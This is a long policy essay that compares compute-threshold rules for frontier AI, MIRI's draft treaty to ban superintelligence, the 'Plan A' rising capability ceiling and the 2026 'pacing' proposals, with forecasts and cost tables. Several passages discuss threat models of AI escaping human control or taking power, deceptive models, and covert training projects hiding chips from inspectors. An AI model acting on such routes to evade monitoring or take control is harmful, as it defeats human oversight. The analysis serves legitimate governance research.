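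*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes how a relative threshold could work. At the start of each quarter, the regulator notes the training compute of the largest existing model. Any developer who then trains a model with at least a tenth of that compute has to meet extra reporting or transparency requirements. The threshold therefore rises as developers train larger models.

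They forecast how many models each kind of rule would cover by 2028. They first projected the total compute available for AI, assuming it would grow 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of the 6.3-fold growth they found in a database of notable models and the 3.4-fold growth in a separate forecast, which they weighted three times as heavily. They assumed that 40 percent of the compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions they had observed from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest received 90 percent of training compute. They ran the simulation 1,000 times to get a range of outcomes.

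| Models covered (median forecast) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 90 percent range for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total so far | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total so far | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Above 10^27 FLOP, total so far | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 | 9–56 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest, new that year | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 7–35 |

The fixed-threshold rows are running totals, while the last row is a yearly count, so comparing 165 with 15 exaggerates the difference. Subtracting each year's total from the next gives about 22 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028. By 2028 the fixed threshold would cover about three times as many new models a year as the relative one, and the gap would still be growing.

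A simple approximation explains both trends. Let M be the size of the year's largest model in FLOP, and s its share of all the compute used for training that year. On Kumar and Manning's central assumption, the models up to any given size together receive compute in proportion to that size. Dividing the compute at each size by the size gives the number of models there, and adding these up from a threshold T to M gives

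new models above T in a year ≈ ln(M ÷ T) ÷ s

If the threshold T is fixed and M grows by a similar factor each year, the number of new models above T rises by a similar amount each year, so the running total accelerates. With a relative threshold, T is always M ÷ 10, and the count is ln(10) ÷ s however large the models become. Kumar and Manning's middle value for s is about 16 percent, which gives 14 or 15 models.

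The stable count therefore depends on an assumption about how concentrated the industry is. The relative rule would cover about 5 models a year if the largest model used half of all training compute, and about 46 if it used 5 percent. Kumar and Manning expect more developers to train at the largest scales, which would lower that share and raise the count. The observed numbers for 2020 to 2023 all fell within their model's ranges, but this offers limited reassurance because they had used data from those same years to set its parameters. Their database also leaves out many smaller models, so the forecasts for fixed thresholds are more likely to be too low than too high.

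A threshold based on compute can also miss part of the frontier. The largest known training run used about 5×10^26 FLOP, so a tenfold band would begin at 5×10^25. Anthropic has already advanced the frontier with less than 10^26, and a developer with still better algorithms could do so with less than 5×10^25. A regulator relying on outside estimates of compute might not know where the threshold was.

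### When a dangerous model falls below the line

The main objection to a relative threshold is that a model can stop being covered without becoming any safer. Suppose that at first only the largest training run can produce some dangerous capability, and that the rule covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute. With *g* = 5 and *a* = 3, the threshold rises fivefold each year while the compute needed for the capability falls to a third. The threshold therefore rises 15-fold a year relative to the compute needed, so after ln(10) ÷ ln(15) = 0.85 years, or about ten months, a developer can build the same capability without being covered.

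If the original run cost $100 million, the uncovered one costs about $28 million at current rates of improvement in chips. A team with $1 million couldn't afford it until about 3.1 years after the original run. For more than two years before then, companies with moderate budgets could build the capability, and the rule would give the government no information about them. Keeping the capability covered until the small team could build it would require a band about 4,000-fold wide. By the same approximation, that band would cover more than 50 new models a year, many from small developers the relative threshold was supposed to spare.

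Defenders reply that the rule is meant to reveal dangers, and that it has done so by the time models below the line gain a dangerous capability. By then, governments know about the danger and have begun to protect people against it. Regulating the hundredth model that can explain how to make a pathogen adds little protection if suppliers already refuse to sell the DNA needed to make it. Governments can then turn to the next danger, which will again appear first in the largest models.

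The reply assumes that preparation keeps pace with the spread, but a purely relative rule does nothing to ensure this. Its threshold rises when someone trains a larger model, even if hospitals have not improved their security. A regulator could instead keep a known dangerous capability under the rule until defences against it were in place. This would require a way to judge readiness. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) could be a starting point, as it offers a method for assessing a country's vulnerability and resilience to risks from advanced AI. But the rule would then include a fixed capability threshold until the defences were ready.

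Kumar and Manning leave open the choice between a fixed and a moving threshold, because it depends partly on whether a model's risk comes from the absolute amount of compute behind it or from its position relative to the frontier. A moving threshold makes sense if defenders can use better models to neutralise an older one. But some capabilities may favour the attacker however good the defender's model is. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

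Pilz and colleagues make a larger concession about systems that nobody can control. Suppose a leading company finds that a model of a certain capability is uncontrollable and decides not to deploy it. As compute efficiency improves, more developers become able to build such a model, and it becomes more likely that one of them eventually will. The leaders can't safely use such a model for defence, and if they slow down to work on safety, their lead shrinks. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare legal powers, including moratoria on specific areas of research, in case a capability turns out to be too dangerous to let spread.

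## The case for banning a fixed level of capability

Supporters of a ban start from the case that most worried Pilz and colleagues, an AI system that its own developer can't control. Suppose the $100 million model from the earlier example were such a system, able to take power from people and keep it. The $1 million team could train an equally capable model about 3.2 years later. The team would be far behind the leaders by then, but it might be no better at controlling its model than the original developer was. On this view, the lag delays the danger but doesn't reduce it.

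Those who prefer to watch the frontier would spend the 3.2 years preparing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) doubt that this would be enough. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, contains a draft treaty, written for MIRI, to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They expect such AI to enable at least one catastrophically dangerous new technology that is too hard to defend against.

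The number of developers matters because a single failure could be enough. Suppose that each developer who can afford the dangerous system has a 1 percent chance of building it in any year, independently of the others. With n such developers, the chance that at least one builds it that year is 1 − 0.99^n, or about 5 percent with five developers, 39 percent with 50 and 99 percent with 500. The 1 percent figure is illustrative, but the access effect increases n every year, so even a small chance per developer eventually produces a large overall chance.

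### The vulnerable world argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, joked about this trend in 2006. Under his "Moore's Law of Mad Science", the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. His serious point was that more computing power makes advanced AI easier to build but no easier to build safely. He also argued that good behaviour by most researchers is not enough if one defector can cause a global catastrophe. At the time he thought halting a technology usually required an impossible degree of unanimity. By 2025 he and Nate Soares had written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the draft treaty addresses what governments should do if the book is right.

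The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gave the argument a more general form. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white, representing beneficial technologies, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other scientists would rediscover the method. Controls on materials would fail because the ingredients are everywhere. Deterrence would fail because, among billions of people, a few would destroy a city whatever the consequences for themselves.

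Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal, the world can't reliably solve problems that require global coordination, and people have very diverse motives. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. He doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

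The more damage one use of a technology can do, the harder the technology can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people who work for a year and produce one bulky, low-yield nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive in a world where that was possible. If the same five people could instead make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years. An AI that ended human control would be comparable to the pathogen. It might also require less malice, because a team could release it while wrongly confident that it was safe. Bostrom has a separate category for accidental devastation, in which even well-coordinated people go ahead because they underestimate the danger.

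He considers a general halt to technological progress unrealistic and ruinously expensive, but he supports slowing particular lines of research, such as laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium. Any method that produces weapons-grade material with less energy or in a smaller plant removes a barrier to nuclear weapons, and he doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would make up for that. Better training algorithms have a similar effect on AI, since they reduce the computing hardware that a dangerous system requires.

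If destruction keeps getting easier anyway, Bostrom sees extremely effective policing as the only general protection against small groups. He imagines a society in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software checks the recordings for suspicious activity. At about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of global output. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of such a system, which he regards as well known, and he doesn't claim that the benefits outweigh them. The prospect of such surveillance helps explain why supporters of a ban want to restrict AI research. If dangerous AI always requires more than an ordinary computer, governments don't have to watch everyone who owns one.

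### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI published its draft in November 2025, after at least one similar proposal. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a "Moratorium Threshold" that no state could exceed and a "Danger Threshold" that would trigger regulation.

The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as any AI so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This is a fixed capability threshold, which the draft enforces through compute limits:

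- Governments would ban all training runs above 10^24 FLOP.
- They would also ban "post-training", or further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP.
- Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to report it in advance and give inspectors access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing.
- Smaller runs would need no approval.

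A new international body, the Coalition Technical Body, would monitor the approved runs and could pause any that showed worrying capabilities. Those runs could use only training methods on an approved list. The body could also authorise exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for activities it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

The United States and China would lead the coalition, but the ban is meant to cover the whole world. A partial ban would last only until the nearest developer outside it caught up. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

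Enforcement relies mainly on monitoring chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to locate every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared facility open to inspection. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) points out that this supply chain depends on a few companies, since Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC makes them on machines that only ASML builds.

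Members could impose sanctions on countries or groups that tried to build superintelligence anyway and, as a last resort, carry out narrowly targeted cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved.

### The limits in hardware

An H100 performs about 4×10^14 useful operations a second in training, roughly 40 percent of its peak speed. The length of a training run is then

days = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 4×10^14 × 86,400)

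A run of 10^24 FLOP would take 29 days on 1,000 H100s, and a run of 10^22 FLOP would take the same time on ten. The costs in the table use the November 2026 rental price of $1.60 per chip-hour.

| Training compute | Rule above this amount | Time on 16 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 29 days | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring and approval | 18 days | 10 | $11,000 |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on post-training | 6 months | 100 | $110,000 |
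| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training | 5 years | 1,000 | $1.1 million |
| 5×10^26 FLOP (largest known run) | | 2,500 years | 500,000 | $560 million |

The 16-chip limit is meant to work with the compute limits. Someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could reach the monitored level in under three weeks, but would need about five years to reach the banned one. Scher and colleagues assume faster training, using less precise numbers on chips running at half their peak speed, and get 7.3 days for the monitored level and two years for the banned one. Even two years is impractical for most projects, though perhaps not for a team willing to wait that long.

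The total ban begins at a run costing about $1.1 million, which is close to what the $1 million team can already afford. Monitoring begins at about $11,000. A ban at this level would therefore apply to small private teams from its first day, even without a further fall in costs, so regulators couldn't begin with only a few large companies.

Small clusters are also the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues think that governments could easily locate data centres with 100,000 chips, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, which is about how many a month-long run at the banned level needs, and they expect serious difficulty below 100. They set the limit at 16 chips partly because lower limits would be increasingly impractical to enforce.

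### Why the limits are below existing models

By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, including DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3×10^24. Because dozens of developers have done this without catastrophe, a ban on doing it again needs a justification, and the draft's supporters have several.

One reason to set the limit below the largest training run to date is that better algorithms would soon make a cap at that level too generous. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the lower limit leaves a hundredfold margin, which would absorb about four years of algorithmic progress at *a* = 3.

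The limit also has to keep anyone from training a dangerous model in the first place. If such a model already existed, governments would have to control how people ran it as well as how they trained new ones, which would require much more intrusive monitoring. The same applies to a model that could do much of the work of AI research, since it might find algorithms efficient enough to make up for the restrictions on chips. The authors give the same answer to people who would rather wait and pause later.

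Existing models could stay in use, since many of them have open weights. The separate limit on post-training is meant to stop developers from using them as a shortcut to much stronger models.

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a limit below what already exists. The treaty required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The comparison supports the proposal's political feasibility more than its specific numbers, because naval planners knew roughly what a ship of a given size could do, while nobody knows how much compute an AI system would need to end human control.

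MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* accepts this uncertainty and bases its case for conservative limits on it. The draft describes its numbers as guesses that need further study. A limit that is too low deprives the world of useful models but can be raised later, while one that is too high may leave no opportunity to correct the mistake. The argument is strong if the worst outcome is irreversible, but it doesn't favour any particular number. The same reasoning would support 10^23 or 10^22, and MIRI stops where it does mostly because of the cost and difficulty of enforcement.

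The uncertainty also gives reason to doubt the draft's own safety margin. Scher and colleagues judged 10^24 safe for the algorithms of mid-2025, and MIRI kept the same figure in its May 2026 summary, after nearly another year of algorithmic progress.

### The cost to harmless work

A low limit catches projects that would never have threatened anyone. No model trained so far has ended human control, so by that measure every past run above 10^24 FLOP would count as a false alarm. A well-funded university laboratory has a cluster of about 16 H100s, so the rules would apply to academic research as well as companies.

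Scher and colleagues try to reduce this burden. They set the monitored level at 10^22 FLOP so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2 used about 250 times less compute. Models trained with around 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed innocuous. Few individuals own more than 16 H100s, though owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored data centre and use them remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do. Scher and colleagues also admit that the draft's definition of AI may be too broad, and want to refine it to clearly exclude things like spellcheckers.

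These measures protect most small projects and many specialised ones, but not the developer of a better general-purpose assistant, whose work the ban is meant to stop. People would also lose whatever future general models might have contributed to medicine or science.

The paper argues that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify the loss, since governments take strict precautions against much smaller risks in fields such as nuclear power. But the 10 percent figure refers to AI development as a whole. The chance that any particular run just above 10^24 FLOP would cause a catastrophe is presumably far lower, and a developer could reasonably complain of being restricted because of a risk created mostly by others. Supporters of the ban would reply that nobody can yet tell in advance which run will be dangerous. If evaluators learned to do so, the case for banning every large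 run would be much weaker.

### Why the draft restricts research

Algorithms can still improve under a ban on large training runs. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip limit to less than one chip within three years. A month after publishing the draft, Scher estimated in a separate analysis for MIRI that the compute needed would fall about twentyfold in the coming year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 200-fold. At twentyfold, the limit would be below one chip within a year. Ordinary computers would eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous systems. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor all of these computers, and think it would be morally undesirable even if they could.

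Sudden advances worry them more than the average rate of progress does. The transformer, the model design behind most current language models, reduced the computing power required by a factor of about 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. A comparable discovery could make the limits obsolete with little warning. An approach other than deep learning, today's method of training large neural networks, might need far less computing power, in which case chip controls would offer little protection.

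The draft therefore restricts research that would greatly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI or reduce the compute it requires. It also restricts work on more efficient AI chips and on training spread across many small clusters, because both would make a secret project easier to hide. The technical body would classify each restricted topic as "controlled", meaning researchers could pursue it under supervision, or "banned". Countries would have to prevent anyone from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal.

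Enforcing this would involve interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think it might be feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Inspectors with access to approved training runs could also check the code for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that someone had broken the research ban. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people working on a different approach with ordinary hardware would be much harder to detect. A fixed-level ban most needs to stop small teams of this kind, and it is uncertain how much the restrictions would slow progress.

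### Research as speech

A law that forbids people to publish or teach an algorithm restricts speech, so a court in the United States might strike it down under the First Amendment.

Scher and colleagues call research restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that no ban on superintelligence could work without them. They also cite precedents. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning it is secret by default even if a private citizen discovers it. Until 1996 the American government used arms-export rules to limit the private use of cryptography. The government can also order inventors to keep a patent application secret for national security reasons.

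None of these precedents settles the constitutional question. The best opportunity to settle it came in 1979, when the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing what the magazine presented as the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case as moot, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the born-secret rule violates the First Amendment. The paper itself says that precedents can show only that a measure is possible, not that it will be effective.

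AI is also harder to restrict than nuclear weapons were in 1946, because much of the relevant knowledge is already in private hands. The paper suggests starting with publication and funding, on the assumption that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Withdrawing public funding would probably raise fewer constitutional problems than banning publication. But anyone working without public money could ignore it, so rules meant to stop small teams would have to go further.

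### Changing the limits and ending the ban

The draft aims to prevent a fixed level of capability, but its compute limits can change. The technical body would track algorithmic progress by testing new models and inspecting approved runs. If waiting posed a security risk, its director could immediately change the FLOP limits, the 16-chip threshold or the boundaries of restricted research.

Such a change would expire after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it. Each member would have a veto. The veto protects both countries against an overreaching agency, but it also favours the existing limit. If algorithms improved and the two governments couldn't agree on a lower limit, the old one would stay in force and allow more capable models each year.

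Critics also worry that centralised chips and lists of researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse these powers, and suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and shared international control. They consider the alternative worse, because if a company built a superintelligence and managed to control it, between one and ten people might end up in charge of the world's most powerful technology. That comparison persuades only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Anyone else would be accepting certain surveillance to prevent a speculative concentration of power.

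The ban might last for decades. Before lifting it, governments might require researchers to show a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. Other possible conditions include strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. The authors think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough. They accept that the agreement could fail before anyone met the conditions. World leaders who suspected a covert project might have to weigh the danger of its success against that of abandoning the ban and building superintelligence themselves.

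## The case for a supervised ceiling that rises

Supporters of a rising ceiling share the fear behind a ban, but they doubt that a ban can last as long as the danger does. MIRI's researchers think the world might need their proposed ban for decades, and it would become harder to enforce each year as training got cheaper. On this view a ban only gains time, and somebody has to use that time to learn how to build advanced AI safely.

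The argument depends on whether an unsupervised project can build AI that escapes human control before supervised developers learn to build equally capable AI safely. A strict ban delays the unsupervised project, but it may delay the supervised developers more, because safety researchers would have only weak models to study. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense for this reason. Models at the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from current models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

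Stronger models could also do much of the safety research. Supporters therefore want supervised development to continue as fast as safety allows and to finish before unsupervised projects catch up.

### Plan A

The most detailed version of this view is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project set out in *AI 2040* in July 2026. The group, which earlier published the forecast *AI 2027*, expects companies to build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years. Plan A is a recommendation written as a story in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the deal, according to the group's announcement, it would have arrived in 2030.

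In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, explains how the deal would work. The two governments don't trust each other, so each must be able to check what the other is doing. They would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate existing chips, and move nearly all of the existing ones to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors could inspect the other's work. The monitoring technology would take a year or two to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, put the hardware's initial cost at a few billion dollars. The hardware would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

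Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba then keep training models inside the monitored sites, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and rate. They have to publish their research, but not their models' parameters, so that outsiders can judge the risks and dozens of companies can catch up with the frontier.

In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops rising, at about the ability of the best human experts. The developers don't yet have to trust these models completely. They keep the models in guarded data centres, with network connections so slow that copying one out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries watch them. Huge numbers of copies work on alignment. Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs are reliable, governments give them the final say over matters like the use of nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon after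 in the story, although Alexander says the AIs should take until 2100 if they need to.

A small team could use the permitted models and read research that companies now keep secret. But the plan bans new advanced open-weight models, and the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the models offered to the public would be deliberately bad at AI research. A team would have to train any large model in a monitored data centre.

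### How long the supervised developers have

Alexander thinks the work has to be finished within a decade or two, mainly because the deal might collapse. The START and New START nuclear treaties together lasted a few decades, until New START expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

Hidden projects set another deadline. The authors estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. For the worst case, they assume that a rival government is secretly using the other 1.5 percent to train military AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, they calculate that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

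In the scenario's branch about a secret Chinese project, superintelligence arrives around 2044. One reader asked why a hidden project would need over ten years for what had been about a year's work before the pause, especially if it could read everyone else's research. The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress. The hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research and development.

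Its modelling, which AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* summarises, implies that a tenfold cut in compute makes the final acceleration towards superintelligence six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. If every further tenfold cut has the same effect, a project with r times less compute takes longer by a factor of

6^(log₁₀ r)

A project with a thirtieth of the company's compute would be about 14 times slower. With about a nineteenth, a year's work would take ten years. The estimate of more than a decade is therefore plausible for a hidden project with 500,000 chips if the company it is trying to match would have had at least 10 million. The estimate is less secure if the hidden project has the full 1.5 percent, or 3 million chips, because the company would then need about 58 million, more than half of all the chips used for AI research.

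This is cruder than the authors' own model, but they are also uncertain and say that team members had different intuitions about hidden projects. They estimate, with an 80 percent interval, that a competent Chinese effort could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

At November 2026 prices, a small private team with $1 million could rent about 70 H100s for a year, roughly a seven-thousandth of the hidden project's chips. The team could never repeat a leading company's research on that budget, but it could copy a published method once a single training run became cheap enough. That point is the last of Alexander's technical deadlines. He argues that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous model, governments that distrust each other can no longer make a deal, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered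 supercomputers. Some cheap measures would slow the trend, but stopping it might take authoritarian-seeming measures or a general slowdown in economic growth.

### Why Plan A relies on more chips

Publishing all research seems to help the people the plan is meant to keep below the ceiling. To limit this, the plan would get most of the increase in capability from more compute and as little as possible from better algorithms, because algorithms spread easily, while inspectors can count and guard chips.

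Suppose the two governments raise the ceiling until the best model has 1,000 times the effective compute of a current model that costs $100 million to train. If the whole gain comes from chips, the new model costs $100 billion at current prices, which is 100,000 times the budget of a team with $1 million. If it all comes from published algorithms, the new model still costs $100 million, or 100 times the team's budget. At *a* = 3 and *h* = 1.4, the team could afford the algorithm-based model in 3.2 years and the chip-based model in eight. If regulators also halved the speed of algorithmic progress, reducing *a* from 3 to about 1.7, the team would need more than 13 years to afford the chip-based model.

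It is uncertain whether regulators could do that. The authors expect publication to help, since a company has less reason to invest in a discovery that its competitors can copy at once. They would also like to encourage methods that work only in very large training runs, since a hidden project could make little use of them. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines an Indian company releasing a technique that its regulator considers harmless. By the time American officials understand the technique, companies in several countries have copied it. The commenter doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, and would rather dismantle the factories that make advanced chips.

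Another commenter fears that researchers will publish a method efficient enough to train superhuman AI on modest hardware. More chips in monitored data centres would then offer no protection. The authors reply that such discoveries seem to have been rare, and that they don't see why Plan A would make them more likely.

Building so many chips also creates a danger if the deal fails. Tom Davidson calls them "dry tinder", because companies freed from the rules could quickly use them for the research the deal had restrained. The plan's safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country can destroy the other's data centres but would lose its own in return. The AI Futures Project is interested in a version of the plan that limits the number of chips, which it thinks would be easier to enforce.

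### Who would raise the ceiling

A rising ceiling needs a decision at every step, while a ban needs one only when somebody wants to change it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for making these decisions. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think it is safe and American ones don't, so the two presidents argue and threaten each other on the phone until both agree to ban it. The critique compares this to a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis, and argues that neither country is likely to let a rival gain the power to destroy its economy without knowing how the two would settle disputes.

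One of Plan A's authors replied that research transparency would be a significant improvement even if governments had to handle each dispute as it arose, and that the team would gladly adopt a better procedure. That is a fair argument for preferring the plan to no agreement, but it is a less convincing defence of a rising ceiling, because economic pressure would mostly push the ceiling up. The authors expect industry to have tens of trillions of dollars at stake in avoiding regulation. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the existing limit stays in force if the two governments deadlock. Plan A would need a similar rule to keep the ceiling where it is until both sides accept the evidence that the next step is safe.

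Another objection in the critique is that China might not want the deal. According to the critique, the American lead in AI is about eight months, and China is ahead in many other technologies, including batteries and industrial robots. Chinese leaders might therefore not believe that falling slightly behind in AI would be fatal. The author concedes that this would weaken the case for Chinese agreement, but replies that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China were catching up.

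Even with a good procedure, the level chosen for the long pause could be too high. Some readers doubt that people would still be in charge after years of living with millions of AIs as capable as top experts. The authors answer that if guarded data centres can't safely contain such models, the pause should come at a lower level. The models working on alignment would then be less capable, so the research might take longer.

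### The pacing proposals of autumn 2026

Plan A needs a treaty that doesn't exist. In the autumn of 2026, senior figures at the leading companies proposed more modest measures, usually called "pacing the frontier". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with Plan A, defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had just signed an open letter asking the American government to support international work on the tools pacing would require.

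In his September essay, Amodei argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up. He wanted evaluators placed inside companies. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments helping where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. In his November essay, Amodei called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He proposed a law covering risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing.

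The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*.

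Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if AI passes beyond human control after six more generations of models, a 14-day wait for each generation would add up to only 84 days. By the same arithmetic, the legal version would add 12 to 18 months, about what Amodei hopes to gain. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop altogether, whether or not its competitors do.

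The common limits suggested by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki are closer to a rising ceiling. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, describes a shared limit based on how well models predict text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the proposal at length and objects that the scores aren't directly comparable between companies. One possible milestone for passing the first limit is a successor to the current practice of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. As in Plan A, the ceiling would rise only when safety research had made enough progress, but companies would be bound only by their own commitments.

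In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026), who also co-wrote Plan A, make a proposal that is easier to measure. Companies would disclose how they use their chips, and an independent auditor would check. Companies would then move chips from research on new capabilities to serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay the final acceleration by about a year. They expect that to be too little by itself, and want governments to use the year to establish Plan A or MIRI's ban.

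All of this is hard to arrange among competitors. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that OpenAI will soon find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree on a method. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomes Amodei's admission that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, especially when the company currently winning made the proposal.

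None of these proposals sets a limit that a small team would soon reach. Amodei's answer to careless developers is mainly defensive, since he expects well-built AI to be among the best protections against AI that others build badly or misuse. He also supports tighter controls on chips, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as a way to restrain China. Pachocki's limits would apply to frontier developers that agree to them. Lifland and colleagues come closest to affecting followers directly. They argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. This should also slow a small team that relies on copying.

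Pacing the leaders can also shorten everyone else's warning. Suppose a company could build a dangerous $100 million system today but waits a year. If algorithms outside the company keep improving at *a* = 3, a team with $1 million can still build the system 3.2 years from now. The company will have had it for only 2.2 years by then, so governments lose a year of the adaptation buffer. In exchange, the company gets a year to work on safety before the system exists. Pacing delays the small team only if it also slows the algorithms. If it halved their rate of progress for that year, the team would be delayed by about four and a half months.

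### The dispute over Plan A's window

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's models with less than 10^26 FLOP, which raised doubts about Plan A's schedule. The plan allows companies to publish their algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to make dangerous use of them. backslashN argued that if frontier models need so little compute, unmonitored clusters will soon be dangerous and may already be. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that the plan's pause couldn't last as long as its authors thought. The disclosure might mean that frontier models take less compute than people had believed, or that better algorithms are easier to find.

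Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Anthropic's statement covers most of its models from 2026, so its strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Nesov guesses about 3×10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0 and perhaps 1.5×10^27 for the larger model whose pretraining Anthropic postponed.

A university cluster of 16 H100s can perform about 2×10^23 FLOP in a year of training. The table gives rough estimates of how many years from now a cluster of the same price could train each system in one year, if chips improve 1.4-fold annually.

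| Compute the system would need today | a = 1.7 | a = 3 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 7.2 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
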